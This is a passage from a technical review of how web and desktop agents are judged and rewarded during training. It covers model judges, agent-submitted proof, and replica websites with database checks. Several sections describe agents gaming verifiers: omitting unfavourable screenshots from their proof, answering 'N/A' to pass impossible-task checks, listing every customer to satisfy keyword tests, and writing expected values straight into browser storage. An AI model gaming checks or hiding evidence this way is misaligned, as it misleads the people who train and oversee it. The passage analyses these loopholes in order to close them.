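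Judges that inspect the result themselves can also disagree with a programmatic check about what the task requires. In one file task, an agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder. It left one copy of each in the original folder. The judge found every duplicate, considered both readings of the instruction, and called the agent's reading "defensible", but the programmatic check required the agent to move every copy. More evidence couldn't have settled this, because the judge had already located all the files.

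The judge may also check the wrong thing. Some of the checking tasks that Dai and colleagues published would miss obvious failures:

- **Moving a note between folders.** The judge looks for the note in the new folder. An agent that copied the note instead of moving it would pass this check.
- **Deleting duplicate expenses but keeping one of each.** The judge confirms that the list has no duplicates. An agent that deleted every expense would also pass.

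ProRe's judge also reads claims about the agent's own steps, so it might still detect these mistakes. But if it relied on the checks alone, training would reward copying the note as much as moving it. A better check for the first task would look in both folders, as another of ProRe's examples does for a photo.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, found similar problems with a judge that writes a list of conditions and then checks each one in the files, settings or screen. Most of its remaining errors came from faulty conditions, for example ones that were too literal or left out the requirement that a change be saved.

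With GPT-5.5, their judge wrongly accepted 8 of 169 failed attempts (4.7 percent), compared with 9 of 150 (6.0 percent) for the best judge that read only screenshots. The improvement was larger for successful attempts, where wrongful rejections fell from 35 to 22 percent. In one successful attempt, an agent had updated a spreadsheet file through a command, but the open window still showed the old values. The judge read the file and correctly accepted the attempt.

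### Asking the agent for proof

The trainer can have the agent that did the task prove that it finished, instead of sending a second agent to check. The first agent is already logged in and can identify what it changed. Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) train phone agents this way in *SmartSnap*. When the agent finishes, it lists the steps that best prove its success, and a program retrieves each action and the screen that followed. The judge receives only these steps, the instruction and the agent's final message.

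The agent can also take extra actions to create proof. For example, the confirmation box disappears after the agent clicks "Add extension" in a browser, but that doesn't prove the installation worked. The agent can then look for the new icon in the toolbar and submit that screen as proof.

The agent can't invent what the screens show, because the program retrieves them, but it can leave out screens that count against it. For example, an agent that ordered the right cereal and an unwanted second item could submit only the product line for the cereal. The training reward penalizes submitting too much evidence, which keeps the agent from overwhelming the judge but may encourage such omissions. The judge's instructions are to assume that anything not shown didn't happen. This protects against a missing order confirmation, but not against an extra item that the agent didn't show.

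A separate checking agent is better able to look for unwanted changes because it chooses the evidence itself. Trainers could combine the two methods by having the judge specify the required proof before the agent being trained attempts the task. For a purchase, the judge could require the full order page, which the agent being trained would only have to open.

### Pages the judge cannot reach

A separate judge needs access to the agent's session. In a fresh browser, the judge would not see the order history, or the cart if the agent shopped without an account. Sharing the session fixes this, but also lets the judge buy things, send messages and change settings.

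Some results disappear before the judge checks the website. An unsaved edit or an open dialog box may be gone, and a price may have changed. Other actions leave nothing for the judge to see afterward. If a user asks the agent to send a message through a shop's contact form, the site may show a confirmation once and keep no list of sent messages. The only evidence is then in the agent's own record, so a judge that checks the website still needs to read that record.

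A site may also block the judge, because visits to the same sites after every attempt add to the kind of traffic that led websites to block the WebGym agent. A judge that treats a blocked page as a failed check will reject successful attempts on the sites with the strictest protection.

### When checking changes the result

A judge that clicks through an account can change what it is inspecting. Opening a message may mark it as read, and a mistaken click on "Buy again" could add an item to the cart. Dai and colleagues instruct their judge to ignore any changes the checking agent caused. This can keep those changes from affecting the verdict, but it doesn't undo them before the next attempt.

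Tests by Shi, Wu and colleagues suggest that such changes are fairly common. They ran each task's programmatic check after the judge had finished. Of 321 attempts, 171 passed when the judge read only screenshots, but between 152 and 164 passed when the judge could interact with the computer. The researchers list several possible causes, including judges that altered the environment and replays that didn't reproduce the original state exactly.

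This also affects the reported accuracy. If a judge accidentally undid a successful change and then rejected the attempt, the later check would count its verdict as correct. Running the programmatic check before the judge starts would avoid this error, and the VeriCUA researchers did so when they trained their judge.

A judge limited to reading pages and files would be safer. This limit is hard to enforce on websites, because the judge may have to click to reach the page it needs. The judge in *Agentic Reward Modeling* had to open a system menu to see whether a setting was on.

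### Time and cost per verdict

ProRe costs about 6.3 cents per verdict, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 cents for the judges that read only the record. Over 50,000 attempts, that would be about \$3,150 instead of \$500 to \$850. Dai and colleagues estimate that the better verdicts save enough to cover the extra cost once an attempt costs more than about 78 cents, because the trainer discards fewer successes. Their estimate is rough because it uses overall accuracy as the chance of recognising a success and leaves out the harm from failures judged as successes.

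Token use also varies widely between attempts. With GPT-5.5, the judge built by Shi, Wu and colleagues used a median of 14,900 tokens per verdict but an average of 59,500, because a few checks were very long. A judge that read two screenshots used about 3,000.

Time may be a bigger constraint than money. ProRe's checks took roughly half as many steps as the tasks. The system can't reset the phone or browser for the next attempt until the judge has finished, so checking only doubtful attempts would shorten the wait. The trained VeriCUA judge used about half as many tokens for inspection as GPT-5.4 with the same instructions and examples, and agreed with the programmatic checks more often.

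### Training with a judge that checks

Two training runs used such a judge as the reward and measured success separately with programmatic checks. Both used OSWorld desktop tasks, not live websites.

Shi, Wu and colleagues trained one agent with programmatic rewards and another with their judge, on the same tasks. The first agent succeeded on 34.9 percent of OSWorld tasks and the second on 34.0 percent. A third agent, trained with the judge on tasks that a language model had written, reached 33.5 percent. The judge could evidently replace the programmatic reward with little loss in performance. But the comparison didn't include the untrained agent or one trained with a judge that only read screenshots, so it doesn't show how much the judge's checking contributed.

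The VeriCUA experiment did include these comparisons. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter agent with three different judges and counted how many of 280 tasks each trained version solved at least once in four tries.

| Reward | Tasks solved, of 280 | Solved among 74 tasks of a kind not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 123 | 13 |
| Judge that reads only screenshots (ZeroGUI) | 127 | 15 |
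| Checking judge without training | 128 | 15 |
| Trained checking judge | 132 | 17 |

The order is consistent with better checking producing better agents, but the differences are only a few tasks. The trained judge also inspected the computer in only about 4 percent of attempts during the run, so nearly all its verdicts came from the record. Its advantage may come more from its training than from the inspections.

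The judge still made many errors. Its verdicts agreed with the programmatic checks on 81.4 percent of training attempts. Its false negative rate was 4.6 percent, so rejected successes can explain at most 4.6 of the 18.6 points of disagreement. Most of the other 14 points probably came from failures that it accepted. The published averages don't show whether the share of accepted failures grew as the agent adapted, as it did with CUAJudge.

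*SmartSnap* also reports that the agent Qwen3-8B succeeded on 10.1 percent of test tasks before training, 26.8 percent after imitating stronger agents that collected proof, and 36.2 percent after reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning added only 0.3 percentage points. Cai, Qin and colleagues chose not to use the benchmark's programmatic checks. Another language model scored the final results from the full record, so true success could have risen by more or less than reported.

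The direct test would be to train a web agent on live websites with a judge that browses them, then measure the agent's true success separately. No published run appears to have done this, and Dai and colleagues left reinforcement learning with ProRe to future work.

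## Copied and synthetic websites with programmatic checks

A judge that opens a live shop's order page can still misread it or find it blocked. The other remedy is to train the agent on a website that the trainer runs. A program can then check the site's database for an order, so no model has to infer from screenshots whether one exists. Trainers get such sites by hosting open-source software, rebuilding well-known websites or having a model generate new ones. The programmatic checks are sometimes wrong too, and the copies leave out obstacles found on the live web.

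### Checking an order in the database

Before each attempt, a script resets the database to the same starting state. The agent then uses the site through a browser, as it would any other site. When it stops, a program lists every row of the database that the attempt added, removed or edited. Let $\Delta$ be this list, $R$ the changes the user asked for, and $L$ the harmless changes that come with them. The attempt succeeds if

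$$R\subseteq\Delta\subseteq R\cup L .$$

The left half requires that everything the user asked for happened, and the right half requires that nothing else did. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) calls these the postcondition and the frame condition.

Suppose a user asks for two boxes of a certain cereal, delivered to their home. $R$ contains one new order with the right address, and one order line with the right product and a quantity of two. $L$ contains a drop of two in the stock count and new entries in the shop's visitor log. The cart starts empty and should be empty again at the end.

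| Attempt | Requested order exists | Nothing else changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders two boxes to the home address | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Puts two boxes in the cart and stops | No | No, the cart is full | Failure |
| Orders two boxes, then places the same order again | Yes | No, there is a second order | Failure |
| Orders two boxes and signs the user up for a newsletter | Yes | No, there is a new subscription | Failure |

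A program that only looked for the right order would accept the last two attempts. The program must also count orders, because the comparison has to ignore order numbers and times, which nobody knows in advance, and without them two identical orders look like one. The trainer must also choose the list of harmless changes, $L$, carefully. If the shop stores a copy of each confirmation email and the trainer forgets to include it in $L$, the program will reject every correct purchase.

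### Hosted sites and replicas

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built a shop, a forum, a software-development site and a shop administration site from open-source software, and filled them with data from real websites. Anyone can host these sites and reset them with a script. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, each filled in with different details to make about three tasks.

For questions, WebArena compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Depending on the task, the answer must equal the stored text, contain it, or have the same meaning according to a language model. For actions, a short program finds the relevant content, such as the newest forum post, and checks it for required words. Two annotators answered each question separately, and a third settled disagreements. Five students completed 78 percent of a sample of 170 tasks. Half of their failures were misunderstandings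 or incomplete work, such as giving a customer's name without the email address.

*REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) contains replicas of 11 consumer websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail, and 112 tasks to do on them. Each replica keeps its data in the browser's storage. When the agent finishes, a program compares the changes in that data with the values the task requires. In one attempt, an agent had to put two items in the cart but added only one, then checked out as if the task were complete. Checking the stored data catches this error whatever the agent reports. However, REAL still uses a model judge with a rubric to grade answers to questions, so only some of its tasks avoid the judge. AGI Inc. now distributes a second version of the task set with the software.

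### Sites that models build for training

Awadallah and colleagues built six synthetic sites for Fara-1.5, covering email, calendars, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, marketplaces and scheduling. To build them, they recorded people using sites of the same kind, gave the recordings to a coding agent, and reviewed each resulting copy over three to five rounds. A model with access to the database then wrote the tasks.

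When the system creates a task that asks a question, it also stores the answer or a database query that produces it. If the task changes something, a program lists the changed rows and a model judge decides whether the changes are exactly what the task requested. This judge can't misread a screenshot, but it can still miss a wrong row or accept it.

Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, automated more of the work. In their system, VeriEnv, a coding agent rebuilds a website from screenshots, tries it in a browser and fixes the bugs it finds. A model then writes tasks, each with a program that looks up the correct result. One task asks for the first apartment in Columbus, Ohio, when listings are sorted from lowest to highest price. The program runs the same search on the site's data, finds "Reed-Hill Apartments", and requires the agent's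 answer to contain that name.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 sites in six fields, including banking and healthcare. They also reward partial progress. Leaving out small penalties for rejected actions and for each step, the reward at step $k$ is

$$r_k=\mathbb{1}[\text{task complete}]+\alpha\big(\Psi(s_{k+1})-\Psi(s_k)\big).$$

Here $s_k$ is the state of the site, $\Psi$ is the weighted share of the task's conditions that this state meets, and $\alpha$ sets how much progress counts. The progress part of the reward depends only on changes in $\Psi$, so an agent gains nothing by adding an item to the cart and removing it again. Finishing the task always earns more than stopping partway. If a task has four equally weighted conditions, an agent that meets three and stops earns $0.75\alpha$ in total, while one that finishes earns $1+\alpha$.

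| Collection | Sites | Tasks | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 4 main sites, plus a map and reference works | 812 | Rules on answers, pages and data; a model for some answers |
| REAL | 11 | 112 | Stored data for actions; a model judge for answers |
| Fara-1.5's synthetic sites | 6 | About 249,000 training samples | Changed rows, read by a model; stored answers |
| VeriEnv | 149 | 7,400 | A program written for each task |
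| Zhang and colleagues | 500 | 6,842 before repairs | Conditions on the site's data |

*WebWorld* (2026) replaces the website with a model that predicts what each page would show. Fine-tuning on 8,000 trajectories from this simulation raised Qwen3-8B's WebArena score by 10.9 percent. But a predicted page has no database behind it, so a program cannot look up what the agent changed.

### Broken sites and wrong answer keys

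A generated site can look convincing and still not work. On the 500 sites that Zhang and colleagues generated, only 48.6 percent of tasks were feasible at first. The rest were impossible because of dead links, missing buttons or contradictory records. A correct check rejects every attempt at an impossible task, so these tasks produce no false positives, but the agent wastes its attempts on them.

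Automatic testing and repair raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8 percent, while simple rules, such as a test for dead links, raised it only to 53.2 percent. Testing and repair also raised people's success rate on the sites from 36.9 to 91.4 percent. Removing the step that looks for impossible tasks lowered the trained agent's success rate on new generated sites from 58.7 to 38.5 percent.

The checks can be wrong even when the site works. Four graduate students reviewed a small sample of VeriEnv tasks, apparently 30 in all. They found that 90 percent of the tasks were possible, but the check gave the right verdict for only 76 percent. The most common cause was a reset that filled the site with new random data, so the stored answer no longer matched the page. An agent that read the page correctly would then fail, as it would with an outdated reference answer on a live site. Chae and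 colleagues describe the checks as reliable because they are deterministic, but a deterministic check with a wrong stored answer gives the same wrong verdict every time. They report that running the program again after the reset fixes the mismatch.

One way to validate such checks is to compare them with a model judge. *TimeWarp* provides rules for 229 of its 231 goals and reports that they agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87 percent of a stronger agent's recorded attempts. If most of those attempts succeeded, however, the comparison gives little evidence of whether the rules and the judge agree on failed attempts.

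### Successes that the checks reject

On AgentRewardBench, rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8 percent, compared with 69.8 percent for the best model judge, but their recall was only 55.9 percent. At the benchmark's overall success rate, these figures imply that the checks accepted about 4 percent of failed attempts.

*WebArena Verified* audits all 812 WebArena tasks to repair such checks and clarify ambiguous instructions. It replaces searches for matching text with comparisons that recognise different ways of writing the same value, and it checks stored data when a task changes something. The agent also returns its answer in a fixed format, with a code for whether it succeeded. False negatives fell by about 11 percent for the one agent tested.

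The repaired checks can still reject valid work. According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), WebArena Verified recognises some completed tasks by the requests that the browser sends to the site. The paper's agent, Baya, can create the requested forum post by another route that doesn't produce the expected request, so the check fails the attempt even though the post exists.

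Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, measured how many successes the original checks miss with a newer agent. They ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four set-ups and reviewed every attempt that the checks had marked as failed. In each set-up, 9 to 14 of these attempts had succeeded, or 15 to 25 percent of all successes. They did not review the attempts that the checks had accepted, so the paper gives no false positive rate.

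Missed successes can distort a comparison. In one set-up, Gan and colleagues raised the agent's limit from 15 to 25 steps. The checks counted 49 successes with the lower limit and 43 with the higher one, which made the extra steps look harmful. After human review, the figures were 58 and 57. Some successes were missed because the agent reached the right result but then ended with an action or answer that the check did not accept.

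These errors also affect training, but errors of format are systematic, so an agent can learn to avoid them. The check that required the bare name "Acadia National Park", for example, rewards short answers. The agent would probably learn to give them, which would make false negatives rarer and be far less harmful than learning to stop at a full cart. If the errors were random, the AgentRewardBench checks would provide a weaker signal than the best model judge despite their higher precision, because the average difference in reward between success and failure would be about 0.52 for the checks and about 0.7 for the judge.

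### Passing a check without doing the task

WebArena includes some impossible tasks, for which the expected answer is "N/A". The published success rates imply that there are 36 of them, so an agent that answered "N/A" to every task would score about 4.4 percent without opening a page. The weakest model that Zhou and colleagues tested scored only slightly more, at 5.05 percent.

A version of GPT-4 told to stop on impossible tasks gave the expected answer to 28 of the 36, which made up nearly 30 percent of its 95 successes. But it also called 54.9 percent of the feasible tasks impossible, so it may have gotten at least some of the 28 right because it gave up readily. The check compares only the answer, so it can't distinguish a careful search from no search.

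Agents can also exploit tests that only look for certain words. If the answer only has to contain the right customer's name and email address, an agent could pass by listing every customer in the shop. An agent can also pass with a lucky guess, as the agent that never opened the classified advertisement did.

Garg and colleagues write that agents can "game" WebArena with shortcuts that real sites don't offer. Their own benchmark, REAL, may also be open to gaming, because it lets agents run code inside the page and the replicas keep their data in the same browser. An agent could in principle write the expected values into storage without using the site. A trainer can prevent this by limiting the agent to clicking, typing and scrolling, or by keeping the data on a server that the agent can't reach directly.

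### Changes that nobody requested

Abrich tested the checks of two benchmarks by making small edits to correct attempts. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated apps through software calls instead of a browser. In WorkArena, they use a browser to fill in forms and order items on ServiceNow, a real business platform.

The checks were good at detecting missing or incorrect work. AppWorld's checks rejected all 168 edited attempts that left something out or changed a value. WorkArena's checks rejected 84 of 93, and the edits in the other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value. A program can easily catch a missing last action, which is one of the errors that model judges overlook.

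AppWorld's tests missed some unrequested changes. One task asks the agent to send payment requests to three colleagues. If the agent sent one request twice, the tests still passed, because they matched requests by recipient and didn't count them. The same loophole appeared in a task about adding songs to a queue. Abrich found duplicates that passed in two of the five task templates where repeating the last action changed the data. A rule that counted the new records rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the six correct attempts.

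WorkArena uses a script in the page to detect when the agent fills in a field it shouldn't. Submitting the form loads a new page, which clears the script's warning. When the check ran only once, after submission, it accepted all 36 attempts with an extra field. Running it after every entry caught many of these, but it still accepted all eight attempts that filled an extra text or reference field last.

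Abrich wrote the edits by hand after reading the checks' code, so these counts show that the loopholes exist but don't measure how often agents use them. Agents did repeat actions in AppWorld's own baseline runs, though, and in 29 failed attempts they sent the same payment request twice.

Three published training methods use a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the payment task. Their rewards give an attempt that sends a request twice the same full score as a clean attempt. Under the selection rule for judges, duplicates would become more common relative to failed attempts but not relative to clean successes. Training would therefore neither teach the agent to send requests twice nor stop it from doing so.

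ST-WebAgentBench adds safety rules to WebArena tasks. *WebForge* reports that the success rate fell from 24.3 to 15.0 percent when agents also had to obey these rules. More than a third of the completed tasks had therefore involved a violation.

### What copies leave out

Garg and colleagues fixed the prices, stock and dates on their replicas to make attempts repeatable. Their agents start logged in, and the sites have no CAPTCHAs or bot detection. VeriEnv excludes payment and login systems from the interface its checks use, and its coding agent has trouble with sites built around video or documents. A copied site also has only the pop-ups that its builder thought to add.

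An agent trained only on such copies gets little practice with the obstacles that stop agents on live sites. It may never learn to close a cookie notice, report a login wall or detect that a price has changed since the last page.

Copies also make some situations easier to practise. A trainer can set an item's stock to zero on a copy of a shop, but can't make a real shop sell out. REAL has settings for slow pages and failed bookings. The agent can also finish a purchase on a copy. On live sites, Fara-1.5's rules prevent the agent that produces the training data from placing real orders or logging in, so those attempts never show what happens after the final step. On the synthetic sites, the agent can send the email or book the flight.

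An agent trained on a fixed copy of a website may learn habits that work nowhere else, especially if it trains on the same copy repeatedly. If the cheapest phone in a replica is always the fourth result, the agent can earn the reward by opening the fourth result without comparing prices. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that REAL's tasks are fixed, with no systematic variation in the starting data or appearance. Changing the prices and the order of products at each reset would remove this shortcut, as long as the checking program recalculates the correct answer. No published experiment appears to have counted such habits in agents moved to live sites.

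### From copies to other websites

Chae and colleagues trained two small models by rejection fine-tuning on 97 recreated sites, keeping only attempts that passed the programmatic checks. They excluded sites that also appeared in the test benchmarks. On 165 WebArena tasks, Qwen3-4B improved from 7.9 to 13.9 percent and LLaMA-3.2-3B from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. WebArena's own checks scored these results, so the scores don't depend on a model judging screenshots. However, WebArena's sites are also hosted copies. Zhang and colleagues also report better results on WebArena and two other simulated benchmarks.

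Chae and colleagues also compared VeriEnv with PAE, which uses model-written tasks and a model judge. They trained agents repeatedly on single sites, and those trained with VeriEnv had larger and steadier gains, especially on shopping and shop administration. In one PAE error, the agent never reached the recipe it was looking for, but the judge accepted the attempt because the answer contained information that looked relevant. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge, because the two methods also used different tasks and versions of the sites.

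All the scores on live websites below come from model judges.

| Training | Live benchmark | Judge | Comparison score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEnv, Qwen3-4B | Online-Mind2Web, 220 tasks | WebJudge-7B | 13.2% (untrained) | 20.5% |
| VeriEnv, LLaMA-3.2-3B | Online-Mind2Web, 220 tasks | WebJudge-7B | 11.4% (untrained) | 24.5% |
| Fara-1.5-9B | Online-Mind2Web | WebJudge, o4-mini | 34.1% (Fara-7B) | 63.4% |
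| Fara-1.5-9B | WebVoyager | WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 73.5% (Fara-7B) | 86.6% |
| Fara-1.5-9B | WebTailBench v1.5, outcome | Rubric judge, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini | 24.1% (Fara-7B) | 32.3% |

The VeriEnv results are the better evidence of transfer because the agents trained only on copies, so they had no chance to learn what WebJudge tends to accept. If the judge's error rates were the same before and after training, its errors would shrink the measured gain, and the true gain would be larger than reported. The gain could still be overstated if training made the agent's failures look more like successes. With 220 tasks, Qwen's improvement is about two standard errors and LLaMA's is nearly four.

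Chae and colleagues removed 80 of the 300 tasks because the sites blocked agents, so the test leaves out blocking, one of the main differences between copies and live sites. LLaMA also reached 24.1 percent after training on existing web data that partly overlaps with the benchmark's source, only one task fewer than after training on the copies. The copies were therefore about as useful as that data for LLaMA, and more useful for Qwen, which didn't benefit from the existing data.

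Fara-1.5's results are weaker evidence about copies, because much else had changed since Fara-7B. The improvement also varies from 8 to 29 points between benchmarks with different judges. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help here, because it gives Fara-7B a negative success rate on Online-Mind2Web when used with the external error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured for WebJudge. Those error rates therefore can't apply to this test.

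*WebChoreArena* (2025) compared untrained agents on hosted sites and on 70 live tasks. GPT-5 scored 48.3 percent on the hosted sites and 31.4 percent on the live ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8 and 24.3 percent. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on the live tasks, at 5.7 percent compared with 3.4 percent on the hosted sites. The models ranked in the same order in both settings. The hosted and live tasks were different, so the lower live scores may reflect harder tasks as well as differences between copied and real sites.

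### Costs and mixed training

Recreating a site with VeriEnv, including its tasks, costs \$3.60 and takes 83.5 minutes on average, so all 149 sites would cost about \$540. At the prices Dai and colleagues reported, that would buy roughly 32,000 to 54,000 verdicts from judges that only read the record. A large training run can use that many verdicts, so copies may be cheaper in the long run. The comparison leaves out hosting and human review, and not every site can be copied. Chae and colleagues list 39 failures among 136 sites, many due to missing start-up scripts or failed task generation.

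Live websites still offer far more variety. WebGym has nearly 300,000 tasks, about 40 times as many as VeriEnv. Adding more tasks to the same copied website may not make up for the lack of variety. Awadallah and colleagues argue that the variety of sites matters more than the amount of data from each, and VeriEnv's agents generally improved as the number of training sites grew.

Fara-1.5 trains on attempts from both live websites (60.0 percent of its training samples) and synthetic sites (12.8 percent). Another 12.5 percent of the samples teach form filling and interaction with users, and the rest mostly teach the model to find and understand things on the screen. Awadallah and colleagues prefer a synthetic site whenever it can support the task, partly because they consider its verdicts less noisy. The live attempts still have to pass the model judges described earlier, so most of the training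 samples depend on those judges.

Training on both copied and live sites can also give the agent conflicting signals if a "buy this" task ends with a placed order on a copy but stops before payment on a live site. Fara-1.5 deals with this by training the agent to complete a purchase if the user has already approved it, and otherwise to ask first.

A copy can also help a trainer choose a judge for live sites. The trainer can run the judge on attempts made on the copy and compare its verdicts with the copy's database. This comparison needs no human labels and would show how often the judge accepts a full cart, a duplicate order or the wrong product as a success. The rates may differ on live sites, but a judge that accepts full carts on the copy will probably accept them there too.
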